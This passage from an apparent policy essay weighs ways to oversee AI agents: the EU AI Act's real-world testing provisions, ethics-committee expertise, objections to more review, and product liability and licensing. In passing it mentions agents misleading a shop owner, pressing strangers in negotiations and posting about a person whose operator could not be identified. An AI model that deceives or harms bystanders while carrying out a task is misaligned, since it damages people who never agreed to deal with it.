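The AI Act's timetable gives companies a perverse incentive to skip real-world testing. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 61 took effect on the same day. But the 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring system that is on the market before its date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, or until August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. For the next year, then, a company that tests its hiring agent on a few applicants needs a plan, an approval and the applicants' consent, while a company that sells the agent across Europe without such a test seems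 to need none of these. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both.

The table shows which gaps each proposal would close.

| Proposal | Institution not bound | Not research | Not "about" the person | Effect too remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider remit for committees | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review as a condition of funding | Only for those who take the money | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conference checks | Only for those who publish | No | No | Partly, through impact statements |
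| Company boards | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | If the company chooses |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, before release | Only for people who participate | No |

### What committees know about AI

Ethics committees would need to understand autonomous systems to review them well. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, screened 657 articles and kept the 28 that dealt with AI, research ethics and ethics committees together. They conclude that committees lack the knowledge, tools and standard guidelines to assess AI research. The sample ends in 2021, before most committee members had used a chatbot. It also includes commentaries and editorials, so part of the evidence is informed opinion rather than measurements of how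 committees perform.

Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) similarly report in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* that committee members in Europe and elsewhere doubt their own ability to handle AI, and that poor understanding can lead them to exaggerate an ethical issue as easily as to miss it. A 2017 review listed 106 ethics courses, none of them on AI in health care. Aucouturier and Grinbaum have since trained committee members in France and South Africa in three-hour sessions, using a checklist, a glossary of twelve terms and three invented projects. Participants' comments helped to improve the course, but nobody has yet tested whether the training makes them better at reviewing real projects.

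A related worry is that review concentrates on data and ignores what the system does with them. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021), in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use*, interviewed 18 researchers in Britain and Canada who applied AI to population health. When asked about the ethics of their work, all of them talked at length about data privacy, storage and access. One had no serious concerns, mainly because the data were anonymous. Just over half mentioned bias. These were researchers rather than committee members, but Aucouturier and Grinbaum report that committees also still focus on consent and privacy. This focus is poorly suited to agents, which can mistreat people without keeping any data about them.

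Training should help committees that lack technical knowledge, but this does not explain the failures in the best-documented cases. The Zurich committee lacked power, and the Princeton board stepped aside because of how it read a definition. More expertise would not help a committee that has no authority over the project. Shaw and colleagues also cite an analysis that found committees well able to deal with some problems in AI research, such as conflicts of interest when technology companies pay for a study.

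### The case against more committees

Critics of ethics committees would oppose giving them more work. When a study involves several institutions, several committees may review it, apply different standards and delay it. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects AI to make this problem worse. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, complain that some researchers now treat approval as a "tick box" exercise to get through before the real work begins.

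The emphasis on consent forms can also do harm. At a 2024 workshop held by the office that oversees American ethics committees, the legal scholar Sara Gerke examined proposals to tell participants more about a study's use of AI. She concluded that such requirements might exclude more people from research and make the findings less representative (Azar, 2024, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI*). An AI system tested mainly on people who are comfortable with AI may then work badly for everyone else.

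Review can also stop useful work. In Michigan, intensive-care units that adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters greatly reduced bloodstream infections. In 2007 the US oversight office found that Johns Hopkins University, whose researchers ran the project, had wrongly treated it as exempt, and data collection stopped for a time. The hospitals could have used the same checklist without asking a research committee if nobody was studying the results. The rules therefore made it harder to find out whether the checklist worked, and the EU's dates for hiring agents have the same flaw.

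The most serious objection to widening ethics committees' remit without also covering companies is that more research on AI agents might move from universities to companies, and less of it would become public.

Defenders can accept much of this and change how committees work. Aucouturier and Grinbaum favour matching the strictness of review to the level of risk, so that a lab whose agent reads published price lists would hear back in days. They also warn that giving committees more work without more resources would make their reviews worse. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies*, which draws on experience from the pandemic, recommends that committees test whether they add value, including by asking the researchers they review. Few committees could now show with evidence that they do, because the harm they prevent leaves no trace, while the delay is visible to everyone.

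Dawson and colleagues propose adding retrospective review, in which a committee looks at what researchers actually did. For most studies this supplements approval of the plan, but for an agent it may be more important than approval, because the plan describes so little of what the agent will do. It would also reduce the pressure to foresee everything, which makes committees slow. However, retrospective review discovers harm only after someone has suffered it, so it works only if the first trial is small.

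### Product safety, liability and licensing

A more radical answer is to confine ethics committees to research and protect everyone else through product safety law. That law applies whether or not anyone qualifies as a human subject, and regulators can order a recall after release, when a research committee's work is usually over.

Safety law, however, depends on standards that take years to write. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, according to the 2026 regulation. Engineers can measure how soon a car brakes, but there is no agreed test for how hard an agent may press a stranger in a negotiation. A regulator that had to approve agents without such a test would have to make the same judgements as an ethics committee, perhaps with less experience.

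Liability avoids this problem because it applies only after something goes wrong. It gives the wholesaler a reason to supervise its agent without requiring anyone to predict the agent's messages, and it can protect people who aren't customers. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products, for example, treats software as a product and lets injured bystanders claim as well as buyers. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not humiliation or a bad bargain, so a shop owner whom the agent misled would have to rely on contract or consumer law. Few people would sue over an unwanted email, even if an agent sent it to a million people and wasted a minute of each person's time. Scott Shambaugh could hardly have sued the operator in his case, because he did not know the operator's name.

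Licensing, which the crash investigators wanted for road tests in Arizona, falls somewhere between these and ethics review. It works when there are few operators and the regulator can find them, as with robotaxis. It would be hard to apply to hobbyists who run agents from their laptops, and requiring a permit for every such agent would be out of proportion to the harm most of them do. A legislature could instead require the companies that supply the models and email accounts, for instance, to record who is behind each agent and to cut it off when a stranger complains. That would not have prevented the post about Shambaugh, but it would have given him someone to hold responsible.
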